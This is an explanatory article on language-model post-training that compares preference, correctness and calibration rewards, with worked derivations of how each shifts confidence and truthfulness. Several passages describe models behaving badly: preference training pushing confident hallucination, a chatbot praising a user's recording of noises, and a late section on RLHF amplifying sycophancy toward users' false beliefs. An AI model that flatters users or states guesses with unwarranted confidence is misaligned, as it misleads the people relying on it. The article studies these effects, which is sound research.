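# Training language models for preference, correctness or calibrated decisions, and whether the three goals conflict

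## Post-training and its three targets

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text. In post-training, its developers shape how it behaves, including whether it answers the question, what tone it uses, and whether it admits doubt. Post-training can reward answers that people prefer, answers that pass an automatic check, or probabilities that match how often the model is right. Researchers disagree about whether pursuing one of these aims damages another, even though most people would presumably like answers that are correct and candid about uncertainty. The main dispute is whether training for preference or correctness makes a model less truthful or overconfident.

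### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to assign higher probability to the tokens that came next in a collection of web pages, books and code. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert puts the usual size of that collection at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

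Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, answered the same prompt with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

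Both models contained the fact, and post-training changed how they used it. Lambert calls this the elicitation view, which holds that most of the ability is already in the base model and post-training draws it out. When the Allen Institute revised its small model OLMoE and changed little except the post-training, the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. But Lambert doubts that elicitation fully explains the newest models, because developers now use far more computing power for post-training. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, reinforcement learning took about 147,000 GPU hours, roughly 5% of what pretraining had taken. By 2026, a single experimental run could use 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours.

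Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to predict those answers, using the same measure of error as in pretraining. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe led to ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them generated by other models. This stage comes first because later methods score answers the model writes itself, and a base model may not produce answers worth scoring. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?"

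Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, so it does not itself target preference, correctness or calibration. The training measures how probable the model makes each token of the example answer, regardless of whether the answer is true or anyone likes it. Whoever chooses the examples sets the target. DeepSeek's developers, for instance, sampled many answers from R1 near the end of its training on checkable problems, filtered them, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 of those that passed, which taught the model to imitate the kinds of answers the filter favoured.

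### What each target rewards

The stages after imitation mostly use reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, some procedure gives it a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The three targets differ in what the reward measures.

| Target | Signal used | What earns reward | Typical method | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Comparisons between answers, by people or by a model standing in for them | Answers that people would probably choose | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF); direct preference optimization (DPO) | Chat assistants such as ChatGPT |
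| Correctness | An automatic check, such as a known solution or a software test | Answers that pass | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 |
| Calibrated decisions | The true outcome, set against the probability the model gave | Probabilities that fit the outcomes | Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR); reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD) | Decision models such as TypeSafe's Jev |

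Preference training suits requests with no single right answer. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost, where a good reply depends on clarity, completeness and helpfulness. Raters see two replies and pick the better one. In RLHF, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then use its score as the reward for training the language model. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

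Correctness training needs answers that a program can check. For example, when asked for the sum of all primes below 20, the model writes out its working and marks a final answer. The program extracts that answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the working. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on inputs with known outputs.

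That kind of reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation, regardless of how sure the model was. Calibration training also requires the true outcome, but its reward depends on the model's probability too, so a wrong answer at 95% confidence lowers the reward more than the same answer at 55%. RLCR, the subject of MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, trains models to produce a confidence estimate alongside each answer. Its developers at MIT say a specific flaw makes current reasoning models present guesses and knowledge with the same certainty.

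### Assistance and automation

The three targets come from Diogo Almeida's talk at the 2026 World's Fair, a conference for AI engineers (AI Engineer, 2026). In *What's next after RLHF?*, Almeida (2026) was asked whether his company's method was just RLVR again. He said it was not, and that every branch of post-training has its own "North Star". He named human preference for RLHF and "log error rates of pure correctness", a phrase he did not define, for RLVR. He said his own company was optimizing for calibrated decision-making. Almeida has inside knowledge of post-training but also a commercial interest in this scheme. He co-authored the GPT-4 technical report and the InstructGPT work, in which, according to AI Engineer's biography of him, human evaluators preferred a model of 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 baseline of 175 billion. He founded his company, TypeSafe AI, with two others in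 2024.

Models solve open problems in mathematics, yet firms still employ people to make simple customer-service decisions. Almeida explains this by distinguishing assistance from automation. In assistance, a person stays in the loop and the model's task is to satisfy that person. He includes coding tools such as Claude Code because how they converse with the programmer is part of the job. Automation aims to remove the person, until the process runs on a server that nobody watches. RLHF collects human preferences and optimizes for them, so it produces good assistants. Almeida says language models always seem to need a human in the loop because their developers put one there.

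Almeida then makes the stronger claim that hallucination (fluent invention) is "intrinsic" to optimizing for preference. A reward model can easily detect and penalize hedging, but confident wrong answers are much harder to detect, so training against it pushes towards confidence. His example is a user who sent ChatGPT a recording of fart noises, presented it as his own music, and was praised for its eerie atmosphere. He thinks correctness training does not lead to dependable automation either. Models that become very good at long independent tasks sometimes stop doing what the user wanted, which he interprets as movement back and forth between preference and correctness.

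The asymmetry in the reward model is a plausible mechanism that researchers can test, but an anecdote about one recording is weak evidence for it. The editors who prepared the written version of Almeida's talk point out that the original InstructGPT account reported fewer hallucinations than its GPT-3 baseline, which is hard to reconcile with calling the problem "intrinsic" in any strong sense. Raters will presumably mark down answers they can tell are wrong, so the effect depends largely on how often they can tell.

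The link between automation and calibration is stronger, because it follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a shop's software reads customer messages and decides whether to issue refunds. A mistaken refund costs $50 and a check by an employee costs $5. The software should then act alone when the chance of error is below 10%, and ask for a check otherwise. That rule works only if answers marked 90% are right nine times in ten. If they are right only seven times in ten, each unchecked decision loses $15 on average, which is more than the check would have cost. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that calibrated confidence is useful because it lets other systems decide when to trust a model and when to fall back on something else.

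Almeida's commercial interest bears on how far to trust the scheme. It gives chat models and reasoning models a branch each and puts the seller's product on the newest one, which also helps market the product. TypeSafe AI presents the scheme this way on its home page. In the talk, Almeida disclosed neither a training algorithm nor reliability results. The name RLCD became public when Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, announced a model that returns structured decisions with probabilities and writes no text. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the goal of RLCD is that answers assigned a probability of 80% should be correct about 80% of the time. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that whether Jev meets this goal depends on the task.

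However, the MIT group and Yaldiz and colleagues both train for calibration without relying on Almeida's account of what comes after the chatbot, so the third target does not depend on TypeSafe.

### Other ways to divide the field

Lambert divides post-training by stage and optimization method into supervised fine-tuning, then preference fine-tuning, then RLVR. The last two match two of Almeida's categories. Lambert also has a separate category for imitation, which makes sense in a textbook about how to build a model, but none for calibration. His stages also show that a finished product is rarely trained for only one target. For example, the last stage of DeepSeek R1's training mixed checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. TypeSafe's diagram puts DeepSeek under RLHF and chat, which leaves out the RLVR training that made R1 famous.

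The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods first by where the training text comes from, rather than by objective. In off-policy learning, the text comes from outside the current model: human demonstrations, stored comparisons or another model's output. In on-policy learning, the model writes the text and then gets feedback on it. The distinction matters because a model trained only on other writers' text gets no correction for the mistakes it makes when continuing from its own. The survey also classifies each stage by its effect on behaviour. A stage can bring new behaviour within reach, change the relative likelihood of things the model already does, or preserve behaviour while developers move it from one stage or model to another.

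Dividing post-training methods by target is the right starting point for asking whether the goals conflict, since any conflict has to arise from what training rewards. But the survey points to a confound in comparing these methods. DPO usually trains on stored comparisons, while RLVR usually trains on fresh answers from the model itself. An experiment that compares a DPO model with an RLVR model therefore changes both the target and the source of the text, so if one model is overconfident, the target may not be the cause.

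The three targets also leave out much of current practice, including distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. Like supervised fine-tuning, distillation is a form of copying, so its aim depends on how the teacher was trained. Developers now use it to merge specialist models. Lambert counts nine teachers behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 and more than ten behind Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Zhao and colleagues see its main role as preserving behaviour that other training produced.

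Safety training also doesn't fit neatly under one target. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a language model judges which of two answers better follows a written principle, and its verdicts replace human comparisons. The method is preference training, but it rewards obedience to the developer's rules, which may include telling the truth. Rubric rewards, where a judge model scores each answer against a checklist for that prompt, fall between preference and correctness. Lambert includes a checklist for a request to suggest museum exhibits. A program could almost check for "exactly five distinct artifacts", but "a sense of intrigue and mystery" is a matter of taste.

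The algorithm doesn't determine the target either. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train InstructGPT to score higher on a reward model, and the Tülu 3 team used it to reward correct answers. *RLMF*, a collaboration between Google and Yale, uses preference optimization to improve calibration by re-ranking answers during training by how well the model judged its own performance. A finding that "RLHF harms calibration" may therefore concern the algorithm, the human comparisons or the reward model, and researchers have to vary these one at a time to find out which is responsible.

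### Calibration, truthfulness and abstention

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. The probability can be implied by the model's own output probabilities (token-probability confidence) or expressed as a number or phrase in its answer (stated confidence), and the two can disagree.

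Suppose a model answers ten questions. It assigns 90% confidence to five of its answers, and four of them (80%) are right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other five, and two of them (40%) are right. The model is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages those gaps. The analyst groups answers of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and weights each gap by the group's share of all answers:

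ECE = (5/10) × |0.90 − 0.80| + (5/10) × |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

The Brier score needs no groups. For each answer it takes the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, and squares it. The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81. The two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones 0.36 each:

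Brier score = (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 2.25 / 10 = 0.225

Zero is perfect on both measures, but they can rank models differently. Keep the same ten answers and change only the probabilities:

| Probabilities for the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.200 |

A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer has a perfect ECE, since six of its ten answers are right. But the shop with the refunds can't use those numbers to decide which answers to check. The Brier score penalizes this failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Ten answers are far too few for a real test, since in a group of five, one answer changes the share of right answers by 20 percentage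 points. Even in large samples, ECE depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups.

Truthfulness is whether what the model asserts is true, which is separate from calibration. Every row of the table has six right answers and four wrong ones, so calibration goes from poor to perfect without any false answer becoming true. A model that is right 40% of the time and gives each answer 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated but mostly wrong. Most people would rather rely on a model that is right 95% of the time and always claims certainty, even though it is overconfident by five points. TypeSafe's claim that Jev cannot hallucinate calls for similar care, because a model that only chooses among options supplied in advance cannot invent an answer but can still choose the wrong one.

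Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", when unsure. If the model in the example declines whenever its confidence is below 70%, it answers five questions and gets four right. The share of its answers that are right rises from 60% to 80%, but the user misses two right answers the model would otherwise have given. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does, and the trade is possible only if the model's confidence distinguishes the groups of questions.

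### Three senses of conflict

People who say that two training goals conflict can mean quite different things, and the remedy depends on which they mean.

Two goals conflict at the optimum when no model can be best on both. With such a conflict, the model whose answers people like best would differ from the one that gives the most accurate probabilities, whatever the training method. Developers would have to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

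A milder conflict can arise during training, when steps towards one goal undo progress on another even though a single model could do well on both. Similarly, a fast two-finger typist who takes up touch-typing to make fewer mistakes will be slower for some weeks, although it is possible to type both quickly and accurately. Changing the order of the training stages, or mixing the two kinds of training, may help.

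In the last case, a side effect, one goal suffers only because nothing rewarded it. A courier paid a fixed sum per parcel stops shutting garden gates, even though it takes hardly any time, because the pay does not depend on it. Similarly, a right-or-wrong reward does not depend on the model's confidence. A developer who suspects a side effect can add a reward for the neglected goal and see whether it recovers without much harm to the other.

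Any of these could explain a drop in calibration after preference training, so measuring the drop does not tell them apart. A mathematical proof can show that two goals conflict at the optimum, under its assumptions. A single model that matches the best specialists on both goals is enough to show that they don't conflict, at least on the tasks tested.

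## What each target rewards, in formulas

Whether two targets conflict at the optimum depends on where each target's optimum lies. For simple versions of all three targets, we can find the optimum with a few lines of algebra.

Suppose the shop that issues refunds gets many identical messages saying that an order arrived damaged. Of these customers, 70% want their money back (answer A) and 30% want a replacement (answer B). Before this stage of training, the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, so it is perfectly calibrated on these messages.

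A chat model samples its answers from those probabilities. It answers A to 70% of the customers and B to 30%, so it is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. A decision model returns the probabilities themselves, and the shop's software can always pick the more likely answer, which is right in 70% of cases. Raising A's probability to 1 would therefore increase the chat model's accuracy to 70%, but it would make the decision model's estimate wrong.

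### Preference

The usual way to turn raters' choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer y a score r(y) and assumes that only the gap between two scores matters:

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

A gap of 0 makes the choice a coin toss, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. The reward model learns the scores by minimizing a loss for each comparison:

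loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose a careful rater looks up what each customer wanted and picks the matching answer. Between A and B, this rater picks A 70% of the time. If the reward model scores A higher than B by d, its average loss is −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(d)). The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This loss is the log score, a proper scoring rule, so a perfectly trained reward model is calibrated about what raters will choose. The uncertainty is lost only in the next step, when training maximizes the score.

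Lambert, in *Training Overview*, gives the core objective of RLHF as maximizing a proxy for human preference, with a penalty on distance from the starting point. The model in training is called the policy, and a frozen copy from before this stage is the reference model. Write p(y) for the policy's probability of answer y and ref(y) for the reference model's. For one prompt, training maximizes

J = average of r(y) − β × average of ln(p(y) / ref(y))

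with both averages over answers sampled from the policy. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The weight β sets how much extra reward a shift away from the reference model must earn.

The best policy is the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β):

opt(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

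Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms, which gives r(y) = β ln(opt(y)/ref(y)) + β ln Z, and substitute this for r(y) in J. The reference probabilities cancel:

J = β ln Z − β × average of ln(p(y) / opt(y))

The policy does not affect β ln Z. The remaining term is a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between p and opt, and it is zero only when p equals opt.

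With two answers, training multiplies the reference odds of A to B by exp(d/β). The odds start at 7 to 3 and the careful rater's gap d is 0.85, so the probability of A ends at 0.84 for β = 1 and at 0.9999 for β = 0.1. The trained model is overconfident even though the rater never makes a mistake. At β = 1, this is due to double counting, because the reference model already favoured A by 7 to 3 and training applied the rater's 7 to 3 on top. If the reference model had given each answer 0.5, the same training would have led to exactly 0.7.

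DPO uses the same algebra in the opposite direction. Any policy p is the optimum for some reward, namely β ln(p(y)/ref(y)) + β ln Z. In the Bradley-Terry formula only the gap between two rewards matters, so β ln Z drops out:

P(y beats z) = σ(β ln(p(y)/ref(y)) − β ln(p(z)/ref(z)))

Developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, using the reward model's loss without training a separate reward model. In the shop example, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is 0.7. For β = 1, the policy then again chooses A with probability 0.84.

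The two routes agree only if the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the comparisons cover every answer the policy might give. Small samples can also cause trouble if every comparison happens to favour A, because a larger gap then always lowers the loss and DPO's optimum gives B zero probability, whatever β is.

### Correctness

A checker compares each answer with what the customer wanted and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over many messages, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The solution has the same form as for preference, so the odds of A become 7/3 × exp(0.4/β). The probability of A is then 0.78 for β = 1 and 0.99 for β = 0.1.

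Moving A from 0.70 to 0.99 raises the average reward by 0.12 and creates a KL divergence of 0.32. At β = 1 the penalty is larger than that gain, but at β = 0.1 it is only 0.03. The rater's scores are on a log-odds scale and the checker's are shares of right answers, so the same β has a different strength in each. The results of 0.78 and 0.84 therefore don't show that correctness training changes the model less than preference training.

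Concentration doesn't always harm calibration. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the optimum for prompts on which a given answer always gets the same verdict. At that optimum, the probability of each right answer relative to the wrong ones has been multiplied by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The model becomes confident in answers that are right. Concentration harms calibration on messages like the shop's, where the model can't tell the cases apart and concentrates its probability on the more common one.

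Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, splits the correctness objective, the probability p(y*) that a single sampled answer is right, into two parts: p(y*) = ½[2p(y*) − Σp(y)²] + ½Σp(y)². The term in brackets is a Brier score, written so that higher is better. The sum of squares, Σp(y)², doesn't depend on which answer is right. It is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly and reaches 1 when one answer has all of it.

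In the shop, moving A from 0.7 to 1 changes the parts as follows:

| | A at 0.7 | A at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the Brier score | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Half the sum of squares | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Chance that a sampled answer is right | 0.58 | 0.70 |

A 0/1 reward therefore includes a reward for calibration and a bonus for certainty that outweighs it. The reward favours certainty even without sampling. In one test, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) replaced a Brier reward with the exact average of a correctness reward, which needs no sampling. This average still favours concentrating probability on the most likely answer, because it is a linear function of the probability given to the right answer, and a sloping line is always highest at one end.

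A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It is a policy-gradient method. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains, such methods sample an answer and change the model's parameters to make that answer more or less likely, in proportion to a number for how good it was. GRPO calls that number the advantage and computes it within a group of answers to the same prompt:

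advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes ten answers to one damaged-order message, seven of them A and three B. If this customer wanted a refund, the mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each A gets an advantage of +0.65 and each B gets −1.53. If the customer wanted a replacement, each A gets −0.65 and each B gets +1.53. These two updates are equally strong and opposite, but customers who want refunds outnumber the others 7 to 3, so the probability of A rises on average. This holds whenever the model's probability of answering A is between 0 and 1, so A keeps gaining until all ten answers agree, when every reward equals the mean and learning stops.

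The GRPO loss in *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) also clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which limits the incentive to move far in one update but does not change the direction of that incentive. The loss has no KL penalty.

Correctness training often omits the penalty. In RLHF, the penalty guards against over-optimization, where the policy finds answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. A checker gives the policy less to exploit than a reward model does, so the penalty is less necessary. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, broadly accepts this explanation and adds that the Tülu 3 team saw models learn mathematics this way without getting worse at unrelated tasks. Practice varies, with DeepSeek keeping a KL term for R1 and Moonshot's report on Kimi K3 not mentioning one. Omitting the penalty makes sense if the aim is accuracy, but the penalty matters for calibration because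 it was the only part of the objective that kept A below 1.

Another option is to count a group of k answers as a success if at least one is right. *Controlling Sharpening* shows that the optimum keeps its form, but the penalty's effective weight becomes β / (k(1 − s)^(k−1)), where s is the trained model's chance of success with one answer. For k = 4, the weight is about β/3 when s is 0.1 and about 30β when s is 0.8. The higher weight preserves some variety on problems the model already solves, but this target doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

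### Calibration

Let q be the true chance that A is right and p the probability that the model reports. The Brier score is (1 − p)² when A is right and p² when it is wrong, so its average is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The reported probability p does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so reporting the true chance q is best. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, extends this to any number of options, where a misreport adds an expected loss equal to the sum of the squared differences between the reported and true probabilities.

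In the shop example, the Brier reward is highest at a probability of 0.7. The reference model also gives 0.7, so the KL penalty doesn't move the optimum for any β. This depends on the reference model being right. With a reference probability of 0.5, the optimum would be 0.57 at β = 1 and 0.67 at β = 0.1.

| Reward | A at β = 1 | A at β = 0.1 | A without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference of the careful rater | 0.84 | 0.9999 | 1 |
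| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Small changes to a score can remove this property. *AlphaBet* shows that the log score is no longer proper if probabilities below 0.001 are raised to 0.001 to prevent enormous penalties. For example, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 1 in 2,000 chance would do best to report zero.

TypeSafe has not published its RLCD method. According to *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of security and privacy, the company has not disclosed the reward function, the loss or the format of its training examples. The available formulas come from open imitations, such as Anthony Maio's eve-rlcd. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) explains why eve-rlcd's reward works.

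The model gives each option a a probability p(a) and samples one of them. The reward is c(a) − p(a), where c(a) is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. A policy-gradient step multiplies this reward by ∇ ln p(a), the direction in which the parameters must move to make the option likelier. Averaged over the samples, the step is

Σ p(a) × (c(a) − p(a)) × ∇ ln p(a)

= Σ (c(a) − p(a)) × ∇p(a)

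= −½ ∇ Σ (p(a) − c(a))²

The derivation uses the identity p × ∇ ln p = ∇p and the factor of 2 from differentiating a square. The final sum is the Brier score over all options, so the sampled steps follow, on average, half its negative gradient. With two options, the sum counts the same error twice, which doubles the score for A alone but doesn't change the optimum.

Subtracting p(a) removes the bonus for certainty. If A is right 70% of the time and the model gives it probability 0.7, A's reward is 0.3 when it is right and −0.7 when it is wrong, which averages 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. B's reward also averages zero, so training leaves the probabilities unchanged on average. If A's probability is 0.9, its average reward is −0.2 and B's is +0.2, so training lowers A's probability back toward 0.7.

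The derivation treats the reward as a fixed number, although it depends on p(a). Eve-rlcd enforces this with a stop-gradient, which ignores that dependence when computing the step. A model that maximized its average reward instead would settle at 0.6 in the shop example and be underconfident. Eve-rlcd also subtracts a baseline, the mean reward of the other answers sampled for the same input. This reduces noise without changing the average step, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and a constant reward therefore favours no option.

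Other open versions obtain a proper score differently. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) adds random noise to the model's raw option scores and rewards each resulting forecast with a proper scoring rule. *Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026) treats a decision as a one-step bandit problem, meaning a single choice followed by a single reward, and defines the reward so that its average equals the negative of the scoring loss.

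Developers who know the right option for each training example don't need this sampling. They can compute the Brier score and its exact gradient, as in ordinary supervised learning, and reach the same optimum with less noise. Antunes and colleagues do this, since they generate most of their training data and know the labels. In one experiment in *StartLux-Decision* (2026), exact gradients improved calibration but sampled ones did not.

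Sampling is needed when only the outcome of the chosen action is observed. Antunes and colleagues give the example of a legal office that sends a court notice to one of its units. The office learns whether that unit was the right one, but if it wasn't, the office doesn't learn which one was. With only two options, this problem doesn't arise, because if one is wrong, the other must be right. Whether RLCD needs the "reinforcement learning" in its name therefore depends on TypeSafe's data, which the company has not described.

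The Brier score gives a weak training signal when a model is extremely overconfident. Under eve-rlcd's reward, the average push on A's log-odds in the shop is 2p(1 − p)(0.7 − p). This is −0.036 at p = 0.9 but only −0.006 at p = 0.99, which is further from the true probability of 0.7. The smaller updates at high confidence slow a model's movement away from certainty as much as its movement towards it, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) interprets them as a pull towards moderate probabilities.

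The log score's push is 0.7 − p, which is still large in magnitude when p is 0.99. Antunes and colleagues add the log and Brier scores together in training, and so does *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026). The log score strongly corrects confident mistakes, and the Brier score is bounded, so a few wrong labels can't dominate it.

### A rater who likes confident wording

Suppose the model can now also word each answer either confidently ("You want a refund") or with a hedge ("You may want a refund"), and the reference model uses each wording half the time. A second rater picks A over B seven times in ten when the wording is the same, and picks the confident wording over the hedged one three times in four when the answer is the same.

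Confident wording raises a response's Bradley-Terry score by ln 3, or about 1.10, which is larger than A's 0.85 lead over B. If the two advantages add up, the rater will choose a confident B over a hedged A 56% of the time.

Training on these choices leaves A's probability the same as with the careful rater, because the bonus for wording is the same for both answers. But the share of confident replies rises from 50% to 75% at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the odds of a confident reply over a hedged one are 59,049 to 1, so the model gives nearly every customer an unhedged answer that is wrong 30% of the time. For this rater, preference and calibrated wording conflict at the optimum, and more training would make the conflict worse. Almeida's argument that preference training produces overconfidence depends on raters having roughly this preference for confident wording, and whether real raters have it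 is an empirical question.

A checker that scores only content gives confident and hedged replies the same reward when their content is the same. With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps the reference model's even split between the two. Without one, every mixture is equally good, and the wording can drift for reasons unrelated to the reward.

### How far real training gets

These results describe a model that has reached its optimum on a single prompt, but real training stops far short of that. Suppose developers drop the KL penalty and take small policy-gradient steps on the 0/1 reward, changing only A's log-odds. A's probability reaches 0.78 fairly soon but takes about 48 times as long to reach 0.99. Stopping early acts much like a penalty, so an objective whose optimum is complete certainty may in practice produce an only mildly overconfident model. The formulas can't predict the degree of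 overconfidence.

The algebra also assumes that each prompt's probabilities can be adjusted independently. In practice, one network handles all prompts, so a training step that corrects its answers to the damaged-order messages also shifts its answers to others. Proper scores don't prevent the resulting errors. Gan and colleagues trained several models with proper scores and measured calibration errors between about 0.07 and 0.14 on test decisions, many of which came from sources absent from the training data.

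Decision models also choose from a fixed list of options, so one pass gives p(a). A model that reasons in text before it answers can reach the same answer through too many chains of reasoning to list, and p(a) is the sum over all of them. Developers can estimate that sum by sampling many times, or they can have the model state a confidence and score that instead.

Even a perfectly trained model is calibrated only for the data it trained on. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, notes that two companies can send Jev the same input and get the same probability, even though the answer is right more often at one company than at the other. If only 40% of another shop's customers wanted refunds for damaged orders, the perfectly trained model would still return 0.7. Molas advises users to treat such outputs as scores and recalibrate them on their own labelled examples.

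## Proofs that the targets conflict, and proofs that they need not

The rater who likes confident wording is one case of a general rule. When training maximizes a reward minus a KL penalty, a short calculation shows whether any given property of the answers, such as truth, length or flattery, will increase or decrease.

### What rises along with the reward

Let g(y) be a property of answer y, for example 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. Write λ = 1/β for the training pressure, so a weaker KL penalty means higher pressure. At the optimum, the average of the property is

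G(λ) = Σ ref(y) × g(y) × exp(λr(y)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ ref(y) × exp(λr(y))

Differentiating an exponential brings down a factor of r(y), so the quotient rule gives

dG/dλ = average of (g × r) − (average of g) × (average of r)

with all averages over the optimal policy at that pressure. The right-hand side is the covariance of g and r. As pressure rises, a property becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the reward.

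Suppose the model can give a hedged true answer or a confident false one, each with probability 0.5, and the reward model scores them 0.4 and 0.6. The covariance of truth and reward is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05, so training lowers the probability of the true answer from the start. At β = 1, that probability is 45%. At β = 0.1, the odds of the true answer are exp(4) to exp(6), or 0.14 to 1, so its probability is about 12%.

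The raters who gave these scores may dislike hedges rather than prefer falsehood. Truthfulness would then decline because the true answers are also the hedged ones.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) apply the identity to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user's message conveys. (Their β is the pressure, which is 1/β here.) Under weak pressure, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with the false belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it.

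The size of the shift also depends on how undecided the model was. The pressure that cut the true answer's probability from 50% to 12% raised the false answer's from 50% to 88%. If the false answer's probability had started at 1%, the same pressure would have raised it to 7%.

Under strong optimization pressure, comparing average rewards can wrongly predict whether training makes a model agree more. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few corrections have very high rewards. For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 2, and the model starts by agreeing half the time. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.2, and at β = 1 the model agrees 62% of the time. At β = 0.1 it agrees less than 0.1% of the time, because the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. If the rare high-scoring answers are flattering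 instead, strong pressure can increase agreement even when corrections have the higher average. A small trial run with a strong KL penalty therefore doesn't reliably predict what a longer run will do.

### Where the reward gap comes from

If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win more often. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 5% are so fawning that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 57% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are about −0.08, so weak optimization pressure reduces sycophancy.

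Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An answer that agrees with the user can feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. A rater who shares the user's mistaken belief may also think the agreeing answer is correct. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the rater also wrote the prompt.

To test whether real reward models have such a gap, the team took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an objection, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers made sycophancy more common as the number of samples grew, while on the rest it made sycophancy less common.

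These results support the mechanism but don't suggest that reward models generally score agreement higher, since corrections scored higher on average for most prompts. The answers also came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, and the gap may differ for answers written without such instructions.

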